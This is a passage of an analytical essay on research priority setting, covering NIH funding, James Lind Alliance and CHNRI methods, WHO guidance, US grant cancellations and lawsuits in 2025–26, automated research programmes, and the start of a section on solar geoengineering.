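A better explanation is that it is hard to get scientists to change what they study. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how hard, using NIH's targeted calls for proposals. Scientists are more likely to answer a call if it is close to their earlier work or offers more money, so Myers could calculate how much extra money it takes to attract people whose work is further away. He found that even a slight change of direction takes a substantial amount. An institute that moves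 $100 million from one disease to another will therefore not get $100 million worth of equally good research on the second disease, at least not immediately.

Scientists can change how they describe their work much more easily than they can change the work itself. When Congress increased Alzheimer's funding, some researchers added references to the disease to proposals that had little to do with it, according to Carter and Gevorkian. Part of the 352% increase may therefore be relabelling.

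High switching costs are a reason to change budgets gradually, but they don't show that the present division is right. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose output may more than offset the extra cost. The cost should also be lower for people who haven't specialized yet. A funder that thinks COPD deserves more research could leave established HIV laboratories alone and pay for doctoral students and first grants in lung disease, though it would have to do so for longer than most budgets last.

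## Patients and clinicians choosing health research questions

NIH rarely has to explain why it spends more on one disease than on another. Other medical organisations have tried to choose research questions more openly, by announcing beforehand who will rank them or which criteria they will use. Two widely used procedures are James Lind Alliance partnerships, in which patients and clinicians agree on their top ten questions, and the CHNRI method, in which experts score questions and a wider group decides how much each criterion counts.

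### How a partnership reaches its top ten

The James Lind Alliance started in Britain in 2003, partly because of a study of knee osteoarthritis. Tallon and colleagues (2000) had found that patients and clinicians wanted better studies of physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease, but that the vast majority of published treatment studies tested drugs. The Alliance helps patients, carers and clinicians set up partnerships, usually on a single condition. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) lists its principles as transparency, inclusivity and avoiding waste in research.

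The first partnership to publish its results was about asthma. In a partnership like this, a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians first surveys people about the questions they want research on the condition to answer. The survey can draw thousands of replies, according to *Ideometrics*. The partnership combines similar replies, drops those outside its topic and rewrites the rest as 40 to 70 clear questions.

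It then checks whether research has already answered any of them, using a test described in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015). A question stays on the list if no reliable systematic review from the last three years addresses it, or if the reviews leave the answer uncertain. A systematic review collects and assesses all the research on a question. Even this check involves a value judgment, because someone with clinical knowledge has to confirm that a statistically significant effect is also big enough to matter in practice.

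In a second survey, patients, carers and clinicians pick the most important questions, which cuts the list to between 20 and 30. Organisers sometimes count each group's votes separately so that the largest group doesn't outweigh the others. About 30 people then meet for a final workshop, according to Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*. They rank the questions in small groups, and facilitators combine the rankings. If the facilitators add up the ranks, a question that three groups put 2nd, 5th and 14th ties with one that all three put 7th. The participants then form new groups and revise the combined ranking, so those who put the question 2nd can try to persuade those who put it 14th. After up to three rounds, the whole workshop agrees on the final ten questions.

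Each of the Alliance's partnerships resembles the first steps of Kitcher's ideal deliberation, but with real people and a single disease. The Alliance announces whose values will count but doesn't ask participants to agree on criteria. One participant may rank a question highly because the symptom is common, and another because it has ruined her sleep for years. Readers of the top ten can't tell how much either reason counted. They also can't use the list to decide whether asthma deserves more money than tinnitus, because each partnership ranks only its own questions.

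### Drug treatments in priorities and in trials

Crowe and colleagues tested whether the mismatch in knee research held more widely. They took the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, on conditions from eczema to schizophrenia, and sorted the 126 treatments in them by type. They did the same for random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that researchers had registered between 2003 and 2012 and that recruited patients in the UK. The table gives the shares as Crowe and colleagues corrected them later that year:

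| Type of treatment | Priorities of patients and clinicians | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, such as exercise, education, psychological therapy and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The commercial figure is unsurprising because companies make their money from drugs, not breathing exercises. The non-commercial figure is more important because charities and public funders could study what companies leave out. A later systematic review, *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*, found a similarly low interest in drugs. Only 25 of its 148 treatment priorities concerned medication, though another 45 were more general questions about which treatment works best, and some of the answers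 may be drugs.

Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British group of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have known how much support there was for studying breathing exercises. A randomised trial of the exercises followed. Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of psychological therapies or changes in health services.

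The way funders invite proposals also seems to affect what gets studied. Iain Chalmers and colleagues had earlier examined trials that Britain's main non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly funded what researchers proposed, and their trials mainly tested drugs and focused on cancer and cardiovascular disease. The health departments, which mostly chose topics before calling for proposals, funded trials covering many more kinds of treatment and disease.

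None of this shows that 18% would be the right share for drug trials. The partnerships remove questions that research has already answered, and because drugs have been tested so heavily, this step probably removes more questions about drugs than about other treatments. The priorities therefore reflect what people want studied next, given existing research, more than how all trials should ideally be divided. The comparison also counts treatments without accounting for what the trials cost.

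The last row of the table is also mixed. It includes questions that name no treatment, such as which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, where the answer could be a drug. But about 24 of the 74 entries in that row would have to be drugs for the gap with non-commercial trials to disappear, and that seems too many. Katherine Cowan, one of the researchers, had co-written the Alliance's guidebook.

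*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* compared research with full questions rather than types of treatment. Only about 20% of the clinical research it examined addressed the top ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis. It is hard to say whether that is too little, since ten questions can't cover everything worth knowing about kidney failure, but it is harder to defend giving four of the ten virtually no attention.

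### Scores and weights in the CHNRI method

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) grew out of the Global Forum for Health Research in Geneva. A panel of 15 experts developed its method between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*). More than 200 published studies have used the method, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*.

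A small team of managers first fixes the health problem, the population and the time by which the research should produce benefits. Researchers send in ideas, which the managers merge into a list of up to 200 questions. Experts then judge each question on every criterion, and their combined answers give it a score from 0 to 100. The five standard criteria are whether research can answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal.

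A wider group, such as patients, health workers and members of the public, supplies the weights, using a method that Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues (2016) explain in an earlier paper of the same series. Each member ranks the five criteria from 1 (most important) to 5. The average rank would be 3 if the group valued them all equally, so a criterion's weight is 3 divided by its average rank. A criterion with an average rank of 2 gets a weight of 1.5. A question's overall score is the weighted mean of its scores on the criteria. The experts' scores are something like the returns in the allocation formula, and the group's weights are the values.

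Suppose that experts have scored two questions about childhood pneumonia on three of the criteria:

| Question | Answerability | Disease prevented | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Would a new vaccine prevent more cases? | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| B. How can health workers get antibiotics to remote villages? | 70 | 60 | 90 |

These scores are invented, but we can combine them with weights from two real groups. An international network of people interested in priority setting gave disease prevention a weight of 1.75 and the other criteria about 0.9 each. A group in South Africa, where inequality has long been a national problem, gave equity 1.30, disease prevention 0.91 and answerability 0.81.

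With the network's weights, the vaccine question wins by 75 to 70:

- A: (0.9 × 80 + 1.75 × 90 + 0.9 × 40) / 3.55 = 74.8
- B: (0.9 × 70 + 1.75 × 60 + 0.9 × 90) / 3.55 = 70.1

With the South African weights, the village question wins by 76 to 66:

- A: (0.81 × 80 + 0.91 × 90 + 1.30 × 40) / 3.02 = 65.8
- B: (0.81 × 70 + 0.91 × 60 + 1.30 × 90) / 3.02 = 75.6

Both groups use the same expert forecasts, so only their values can explain their different rankings. Equal weights aren't neutral either, since they put the village question ahead by 73 to 70.

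The weights have had much less effect in real exercises. Yoshida and colleagues report that in South Africa the same 20 questions ranked highest with and without the weights. In an Indian exercise on diseases that people catch from animals, the top 15 were also the same. The weighting formula may be one reason. If half of a group ranks equity first and the other half ranks it last, equity's average rank is 3 and its weight is 1, the same as if nobody had been asked. A group that disagrees strongly about values can therefore leave the ranking unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues think it would be premature to conclude that expert scores alone are enough.

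The managers' early decisions may matter more. Of the first 50 exercises, 47 looked for results within ten years. Rudan and colleagues think this partly explains why research on delivering existing treatments so often ranked highest. They think the priorities would very likely have shifted toward basic research and new treatments if the exercises had allowed 20 or 30 years and addressed a less deadly problem. Only 11 of the 50 used low cost as a criterion, and without a cost estimate, a funder can't tell from the ranking which question offers the most for its money.

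### What WHO asks of anyone who chooses research

In June 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched guidance on the ethics of setting priorities in health research, along with a book of example cases. The guidance is for anyone who decides what research to support or conduct, including funders, governments, researchers and patient groups (WHO, 2025). It mainly calls on them to make these decisions explicitly and on ethical grounds, according to *WHO Releases New Guidance on the Ethics of Health Research Priority Setting* (2025) from GloPID-R, a network of funders that helped develop the guidance.

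*WHO's criteria for ethical health research priority-setting* (2026) lists the guidance's four criteria: optimizing social value, following fair procedures, respecting special obligations and assessing risks. While the guidance was still a draft, two WHO officials, Littler and Reis (2024), described possible special obligations in *Equity and Health Research Priority Setting*. They wrote that governments should support research relevant to their own residents and make restitution to populations the state has harmed, and that rich countries also have substantial obligations abroad. They also wrote that charities should follow their declared mission but consider whether to change it, and that companies should pursue profit only when the research is also valuable to society.

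Littler and Reis say that priority setting happens whenever someone decides or recommends what research will be done. It can be implicit, as when a funder creates a new grants programme. University of Pretoria's *WHO Launches New Ethical Guidance on Health Research Priority Setting* (2025) adds that the guidance covers funders when they set eligibility rules and review applications. Suppose a funder accepts applications only from people with hospital posts, perhaps just to simplify its paperwork. Physiotherapists who work elsewhere can no longer apply, and their patients' questions become less likely to be answered, just as if the funder had ranked those questions last.

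Littler and Reis argue that research priorities must be set explicitly because they affect who benefits from research, and who should benefit is an ethical question. But a funder could divide its money fairly without telling anyone how, so the argument needs another premise, presumably that other people must be able to check whether the division is fair.

The criteria leave many decisions to funders. An American funder with obligations to both its own residents and patients abroad, for example, still has to decide how much HIV research to give up for research on lung disease. *WHO's criteria for ethical health research priority-setting* concludes that the criteria can help correct imbalances in research on climate and health, but only if they are specified further. WHO did not intend the guidance as a rigid protocol and expects to revise it with experience. That is sensible for a document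 with such a wide audience, but it means two funders could follow the guidance and end up with very different budgets.

### Who takes part

The James Lind Alliance says that patients, carers and clinicians are equally represented on a partnership's steering group. But someone has to start the partnership and find the money for it, which is easier for diseases with an organised charity. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed a person who had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society supported the eczema partnership, but cellulitis had no such organisation and too few people willing to keep the work going. Advocacy can thus affect which patients get a top ten, much as it affects which diseases get attention from Congress.

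Some people invited to join these partnerships refuse. A patient organisation set up a partnership on chronic Lyme disease, a condition whose cause and treatment are in dispute, and could not recruit any clinical researchers for its steering group. Some researchers seemed to feel that the partnership shouldn't be happening. Children have been hard to include because, as Postma, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note, there had been no specific guidance on how to involve people under 18.

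CHNRI exercises rely mostly on experts. Yoshida and colleagues found that 38 of the first 50 never asked a wider group for its views, which amounts to giving every criterion the same weight. Seven exercises formed their own groups, usually of 20 to 70 people, many of them researchers, clinicians or officials. Yoshida and colleagues call these numbers disappointingly small and would like 500 to 1,000 people in a national exercise.

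Organisers also hear complaints about what participants leave out. One partnership leader told Staley and colleagues that patients and clinicians would never raise some basic science questions that could be key to medical progress. *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* (2018) raises a different concern, that many exercises rely heavily on the burden of disease and so tend to undervalue research outside biomedicine that could help reduce health disparities.

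### Whether a second attempt would give the same list

Researchers have run statistical simulations on data from CHNRI exercises to find how many experts are needed before adding more is unlikely to change the ranks. These simulations only address chance differences between similar experts. Typically 30% to 70% of the people invited respond, and Rudan and colleagues don't know whether those who decline would have scored the questions differently. A small team also decides how to merge and word the questions, and another team might have made different choices.

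The evidence on the James Lind Alliance comes mainly from interviews. For *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 people involved in a project on juvenile arthritis. They concluded that uncertainties in the process may influence which questions reach the top ten. A direct test would be to give the same shortlist to two separate workshops of 30 people and compare their top tens. If only half of the questions appeared on both lists, a funder should give more weight to the whole shortlist than to the exact ten.

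### Whether funders act on the results

By 2020 more than 100 partnerships had used the Alliance's approach, but Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten topics had received funding. They interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships, and the few figures they report vary widely. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss counted nine funded projects on its priorities, including fellowships, systematic reviews and a feasibility study. Seven years after the Lyme disease partnership, nobody in the UK had done any research on its priorities. Similarly, Rudan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the developers of the CHNRI method still had to demonstrate at least some impact on funders.

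Even the nine hearing projects don't show that the list made a difference, because some might have gone ahead without it. Staley and colleagues found that researchers tended to use a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they had already planned. They heard of nobody who had changed plans to take up a priority, or dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. This fits the earlier evidence from NIH that it takes a lot of money to make scientists change direction. Some interviewees also worried that researchers would exploit broadly worded priorities to justify their favourite projects.

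Staley and Crowe's account is less favourable than might be expected from two people who had worked with such partnerships for years, but they do report benefits that would not show up in a count of funded projects. Some clinicians said that hearing from patients had changed how they practised. The tinnitus partnership found that there were no clinical guidelines for children and assembled a group to write them.

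The lists seem to have the most influence when the organisation behind a partnership has its own research money or keeps working with funders afterwards. Charities have built priorities into their strategies and issued calls for research on them, though none of the charities interviewed funds only top-ten topics. Some calls drew a poor response because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. One funder wrote a call without speaking to anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could write a proposal.

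The National Institute for Health Research, a public funder in England, did better with a priority on continence problems in disabled children. It asked for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents working with one team of applicants pointed out that this would miss everything families do themselves. The team added what families do to its proposal and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

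Some charities now ask applicants to tick a box if their project addresses a priority, which makes these projects easier to count but doesn't show what would have happened without the priority list. Partnerships publish their whole shortlist as well as the top ten, so an audit could compare funding for the questions that just made the ten with funding for those that narrowly missed it. If both groups got about the same amount, the final ranking would have had little effect.

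## US research funding since 2025 under declared government priorities

Since 2025 the US government has published research priorities and cancelled grants that don't fit them. Patient partnerships also publish their priorities, but they rarely control any money. US funding is therefore a good test of the objection that an official list of values encourages political control.

### The grantmaking order of August 2025

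President Trump signed Executive Order 14332 on August 7, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), applies to grants that agencies award at their own discretion, which include most research grants. Each agency head has to put a "senior appointee", someone in a political post and not a career civil servant, in charge of a new review process:

1. An appointee approves every announcement that invites applications.
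2. At least one expert in the field reviews each application for scientific research. This can be a member of the review panel, an agency official or an outsider.
3. Before the agency makes an award, the panel or the program office discusses the application with an appointee, who checks that it fits agency priorities and the national interest.
4. Appointees review awards again every year, for progress and for consistency with agency priorities.

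Peer review can continue, but only as advice. Appointees must use their own judgment and may not "routinely defer" to others' recommendations. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". They may not support racial preferences, the denial that sex is binary, illegal immigration or "anti-American values". Agencies must also include grant terms that let them end an award for convenience, for instance when it no longer advances agency priorities.

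Other parts of the order are less partisan and reflect value judgments that a funder of any party might make. Under these provisions, agencies should prefer institutions with lower overheads when all else is equal, spread money beyond "repeat players", and fund some work that could lead to long-term breakthroughs.

The order is much clearer about whose priorities count than about what they are. It does not define "anti-American values" or the national interest. An economist who wants to study how tariffs affect farm incomes can't tell from the order whether an unwelcome result would count against her next application.

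### The NIH priorities statement

A week later, NIH director Bhattacharya (2025) named more specific priorities in *Advancing NIH’s Mission Through a Unified Strategy*, including chronic childhood disease, nutrition, autism, artificial intelligence, replication studies and alternatives to animal testing. He added that NIH would keep supporting research on the full range of biomedical topics, and he presented the list as a way of "transparently establishing priorities".

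Parts of the statement are usefully frank. Staff should consider whether a project with foreign partners is likely to improve Americans' health, since American taxpayers fund it. For HIV, the stated aim is to end the epidemic in the United States, mainly by getting existing treatments to more people. Outsiders previously had to guess whether NIH's large HIV budget reflected concern for patients abroad. Now they can read that the priority is the epidemic at home, and they can object to that priority.

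Elsewhere the statement presents value judgments as scientific findings. Citing a government review of the literature on children with gender dysphoria, Bhattacharya wrote that there are "clearly more promising avenues" than studies that use puberty blockers, hormones or surgery. One avenue he preferred was research on the harms these treatments may have caused. A funder can reasonably decline to study a treatment, but paying only for research on its harms comes close to choosing the conclusion, which the value-free ideal forbids.

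Bhattacharya revised the statement on July 2, 2026. It now calls for research on the "utility" of these treatments instead of their harms. The 2025 version had also promised to support research on redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, as a measurable cause of poor health among minorities. The revision drops that example and adds a closing line that commits NIH to following court orders. The page gives the date of the revision but doesn't list the changes, so readers need the old version to see what NIH removed.

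Fierce Biotech's *NIH chief calls for immediate research review, dangling threat of project termination* reported that Bhattacharya sent staff a memo ordering a review of their research on the day he published the public statement. He wrote that work outside the priorities "may be restricted, paused, not renewed or terminated". NIH also left this penalty out of the public statement.

He also changed how the institutes choose among new applications. According to slides from NIH (2025), about half of the institutes had used fixed cut-offs, funding applications whose peer review scores fell within a certain percentile. They now weigh the scores alongside their strategic priorities, the balance of their portfolio and the applicant's career stage. An institute that funded the top 10%, for example, would have funded a heart study at the 9th percentile and rejected a lung study at the 12th, even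 if it already had dozens of heart studies and hardly any on lungs. It can now choose the lung study. This corrects a weakness of relying on scores, but the same discretion would also let an official favor a study for partisan reasons.

### What the government cancelled

The cancellations began months before the order and the statement. In early 2025 Trump told agencies to end grants that involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "gender ideology" or "environmental justice". Waldman (2025) reports in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that NIH had ended hundreds of grants by June 2025.

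Katie Edwards, a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, lost six NIH grants. She told Michigan Public's *Michigan scientists concerned about proposed rule to politically control research funding* (2026) that the cuts interrupted suicide interventions for teenagers while families were taking part. Her university paid to wind the work down safely. NIH later reinstated the grants, but an interruption like this can ruin a study, and it breaks a promise to the participants.

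Other agencies made similar cuts. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports that a dispute over $59 million from the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities reached the Supreme Court. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, claimed to have cancelled $110 billion in grants and contracts across the government, although the savings may have been far smaller. These figures don't break down the losses by field of research.

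The researchers in that dispute complained that agencies had picked out grants by keywords such as "diversity". A search for that word also returns grants to ecologists who count plant species. Among studies of human diversity, it doesn't separate those that promote a policy from those that test whether the policy works.

### How the lawsuits stand in late 2026

In June 2025 a federal judge called the NIH grant terminations "void and illegal" and said they discriminated by race and against LGBTQ people. He ordered 800 grants restored, according to Michigan Public, but litigation over NIH grants continues. In September 2026 researchers filed another proposed class action. They argue in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) that Congress designed NIH's procedures to support science "insulated from partisan preconceptions". They accuse the agency of suppressing "disfavored" viewpoints on gender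 identity, climate change and other topics, according to Law360's *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told*.

The $59 million dispute concerns researchers at the University of California. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 3–0 that the agencies had probably violated the constitutional right to free speech by ending grants to suppress views the government disagreed with. The court distinguished this from declining to fund a program at all. On that reasoning, the government could presumably close a program on workplace training, but could not keep the program and cancel only the studies that favour diversity training.

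On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, so the grants continue for now, but the justices did not decide who was right. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let only researchers with a free-speech claim sue in the ordinary federal courts. Others have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. Another appeals court has lifted an injunction against the same two presidential orders, so a researcher's chances depend partly on where she lives.

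A Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration can't end grants it has already awarded solely because of the president's current priorities, and on November 3 she refused to suspend that judgment, according to Manganis (2026) in *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

The administration has tried to write its powers into regulation. The 2025 order directed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise the rules for all federal grants, and OMB proposed a new version on May 29, 2026. According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, by AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the rule, it would let appointees override peer reviewers and let agencies end grants when priorities change.

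Congress has blocked the rule until December 11, 2026, in a law that keeps the government funded. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Many members probably voted for it mainly to avoid a government shutdown, so the margins are weak evidence of their views on the rule. AIBS says other agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies.

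### The arguments over political control

The government defends its priorities mainly on grounds of accountability. Trump's order describes tax revenue as money the government holds in trust for the American people. Voters can remove a president who spends it badly, but not a review panel. Earlier priorities were political too, as the lobbying behind several NIH institutes shows. Solicitor General John Sauer, the administration's top courtroom lawyer, argued that the government may choose which viewpoints to support when it pays for speech. He warned that the Ninth Circuit's ruling would "hamstring every future administration".

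Accountability to voters is a good argument for letting elected officials divide money between cancer and nutrition, but a much weaker one for letting their appointees choose individual grants. Hardly any voters know which virology proposals an agency funded, so an appointee who rejects a good one has little to fear from them.

The order also states that many federally funded results can't be reproduced and that too much money goes to overheads. Replication studies and lower overheads would address these problems directly, but political review would not, because an appointee without training in a field can't tell which of its studies will replicate. The order cites an unnamed study for its claim that over a quarter of the National Science Foundation's new grants went to DEI and other "far-left initiatives", and such a figure depends heavily on what the study counted.

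Critics of the executive order on federal grants mostly defend expert judgment. Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called the order an attempt to subvert peer review. She wrote for FASEB, which has an interest in the old system because its member societies represent many of the people who win grants. But judging whether a proposed experiment would work takes expertise, and the order requires only one expert, who may be an agency official.

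The legal scholar David Super makes a different objection in Talking Points Memo's *Congress May Actually Try to Put a (Temporary) Limit on Trump’s Latest*. He says that Congress sets the conditions for receiving money, and that the administration can't add its own to withhold money from people who meet Congress's conditions.

### Stated values, authority and challenge

Three questions have different answers: whether the government stated its values, whether it had the authority to set them, and whether anyone could challenge the result.

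The government has only partly stated its values. In early 2025, Trump named the topics he opposed, but agencies used keywords to find grants, and the researchers affected had no published test to check their work against. NIH published a fairly detailed list of priorities that August, after it had cancelled hundreds of grants. Even that list rarely mentions what the new priorities will displace.

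Several of the lawsuits are mainly about who has authority over the funding. The principle that elected officials answer for public money doesn't settle whether the president or Congress should decide. In September 2026, a judge held that agencies may not penalize applicants for meeting criteria that Congress told the agencies to promote, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*. Another ruled that the Education Department had unlawfully put new conditions on research funds. The same month, news leaked that the White House was considering an order that would let OMB's director block NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, replied that OMB "should not be involved in any agency decisions on the awards of grants". Within days the White House was reportedly backing away from the order, according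 to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*.

Challenging a decision has been possible but slow. The order gives applicants no right to any particular level of review, so most challenges have gone through the courts. The proposed OMB rule went through public comment. AIBS says that after reading thousands of comments, the National Science Foundation removed from its own draft guidance the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal.

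The case therefore gives some support to the objection to stated values, but less than it may seem. Federal rules already contained a clause that lets an agency end an award if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Where a grant includes this clause, a new government can change what the researcher agreed to by rewriting the published list of priorities. But the administration began cancelling grants before NIH had published its list, and it could do so because it controlled the agencies. Keeping the earlier priorities vague would not have stopped it. Openness also helped the people who sued, because orders that name the ideas they target are good evidence of viewpoint discrimination.

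Applying new priorities only to new awards, as the Massachusetts ruling suggests, would be a better protection than vagueness. If every grant lasts five years and a fifth of them end each year, a president can redirect 80% of the money in one term without cancelling any grants. Voters would still get a different research agenda, and researchers could finish their funded projects.

### The Genesis Mission

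In November 2025 Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to automate research. The fullest critique is *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), by Emmanuel Jeannot, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria. Jeannot describes a plan to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across 17 national laboratories, with Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners. AI agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and suggest what to do next. The official goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years.

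The program covers energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security, quantum computing and the electricity grid. Jeannot puts its scale at tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown or source, so the figure is a poor guide to what the government has committed.

He argues that Genesis captures the scientific agenda. He writes that thousands of researchers following their own curiosity used to shape that agenda, but a few political and industrial actors chose the questions for Genesis. Climate science is missing, which he considers deliberate, since the administration has downgraded climate research and turned the Energy Department away from it. He also thinks the companies involved have an interest in steering science toward problems that are easy to compute and profitable to solve.

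"Capture" seems too strong a word for what happened inside the laboratories. Governments built many of them for national purposes, including nuclear weapons, and Genesis openly states similar aims. Jeannot's explanation for why climate science was left out is plausible, but he infers it from the administration's record and cites no document in which officials give this reason.

His better argument concerns everyone else. Governments change, but the machines they build remain, and research that can't use them will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. How much money ought to follow the machines depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose automation lets a dollar of materials research do the work of four, climate research stays as it was, and a funder values both equally:

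- If returns grow like the square root of spending, the best split moves from 50/50 to 80/20 in favour of materials.
- If returns are logarithmic, it stays at 50/50.
- If they diminish faster, like −1/x, materials should get only a third, because the cheaper research has already found most of what is there.

So a funder can't assume that a field deserves more money just because machines have made it more productive. Funders may give such fields more money anyway, since an expensive facility looks wasteful when idle.

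### Priorities inside ranking rules

An automated laboratory can propose far more experiments than it can run, so it needs a rule for ranking them. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) describes this problem from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his example, agents generate 10,000 candidate materials for an extreme environment, simulations cut these to 40, the program makes six, and the instrument schedule has room for only two. Someone may then have to choose between the material scientists would learn most from and the one needed for an urgent mission.

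If software makes that choice, it must contain the weights for each criterion, and changing them can reverse the ranking, as in the CHNRI method. In a CHNRI exercise, a group of people can rank the criteria, and anyone can read the result. In a laboratory, a programmer might give information 60% of the weight and the mission 40% because that split looked reasonable, and the software could apply the rule to thousands of experiments before anyone noticed. DeBardeleben cites Alvin Weinberg's work on scientific choice and concludes that automation does not solve the problem of values. He wants every ranking rule to have an institutional owner and a record of its changes.

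Even with good weights, software that ranks experiments one at a time may choose experiments that all depend on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben therefore suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the whole program. How much to reserve is another value judgment, because those experiments will usually score worse on the other criteria.

### Why people might keep the choice of questions

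Ross King, a pioneer of robot scientists, says in his survey of the field, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), that people are still better than machines at finding questions that are important and not merely tractable. He may well be right, but that is a weak reason to keep people in charge, because it stops applying once machines catch up.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) grant that an AI might predict perfectly what people value, and they welcome systems that collect preferences and propose research agendas. But they hold that a community partly forms its values by deliberating, so an AI that chose correctly would still bypass the process that gives the choice its authority. They compare this to an election, where announcing a prediction would not replace the vote even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty.

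The comparison is persuasive about authority, but few research agendas have come from anything like an election. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and argue that it is a reason to include more people in the deliberation. They also admit that human direction can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests.

They cite Kitcher in support, but his ideal fits their argument less well than they suggest. The deliberation he describes is imaginary, so an AI that predicted its outcome perfectly would satisfy his standard even if nobody discussed anything. To rule this out, we have to value the discussion itself, which is closer to Dewey's view of democracy.

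Heidari and Mohseni ask that people set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, give reasons for the proposals they adopt, keep real power to reject proposals, and override the AI openly. Officials have already used AI to make funding decisions in a much cruder way. According to Mint, the New York Times reported in March 2026 that DOGE staff had relied on ChatGPT to select which humanities grants to target. If the staff simply accepted its answers, they did not meet these conditions, even though people were formally in charge.

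## Solar geoengineering research

Many opponents of solar geoengineering research would reject it even if it were free, whereas funders usually turn a project down because they would rather spend the money on something else.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. In the best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, high in the atmosphere. Volcanoes sometimes do the same, and temperatures fell for a while after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. In marine cloud brightening, ships would spray fine sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter. Neither method removes carbon dioxide. Particles in the stratosphere last only about a year, so someone would have to keep replacing them, in growing amounts if emissions continued. If the injections suddenly stopped, decades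 of masked warming could occur within about ten years, an effect scientists call termination shock.

According to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025), scientists understand the likely effect of solar geoengineering on global temperature reasonably well. They know much less about how it would affect monsoons, farming and ecosystems in particular regions, or relations between countries.

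### From taboo to public programme

The idea dates from the 1960s, but most climate scientists long avoided it. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), Jessica Wan, a climate scientist in California, says people typically saw it as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, called for research in a 2006 paper. He thought cutting emissions was the better solution, but had little hope that governments would do it in time. The subject stayed on the fringes of climate science for several more years.

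In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed an outdoor experiment, SCoPEx. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate into the stratosphere, less material than a typical flight emits, and instruments would measure how the air's chemistry changed. In 2021 the team planned to test the equipment in northern Sweden without releasing anything. Indigenous Sami leaders objected, the team called off the test, and Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, also stopped researchers who were spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier. Local officials had learned the full scope of the experiment only after it began. Talati, who sat on Harvard's advisory committee, reports that independent studies found no harm to health or the environment in Alameda. The objections to both projects were mostly about who gets to decide on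 such research and what it might lead to.

The British government then became the world's largest funder of the field. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research, set aside £56.8 million for a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. In May 2025 it announced £45 million for 21 projects, five of them with outdoor experiments, according to SRM360's *UK’s ARIA Announces £45m Funding for 21 “Climate Cooling” Research Projects*. ARIA has since added a 22nd project.

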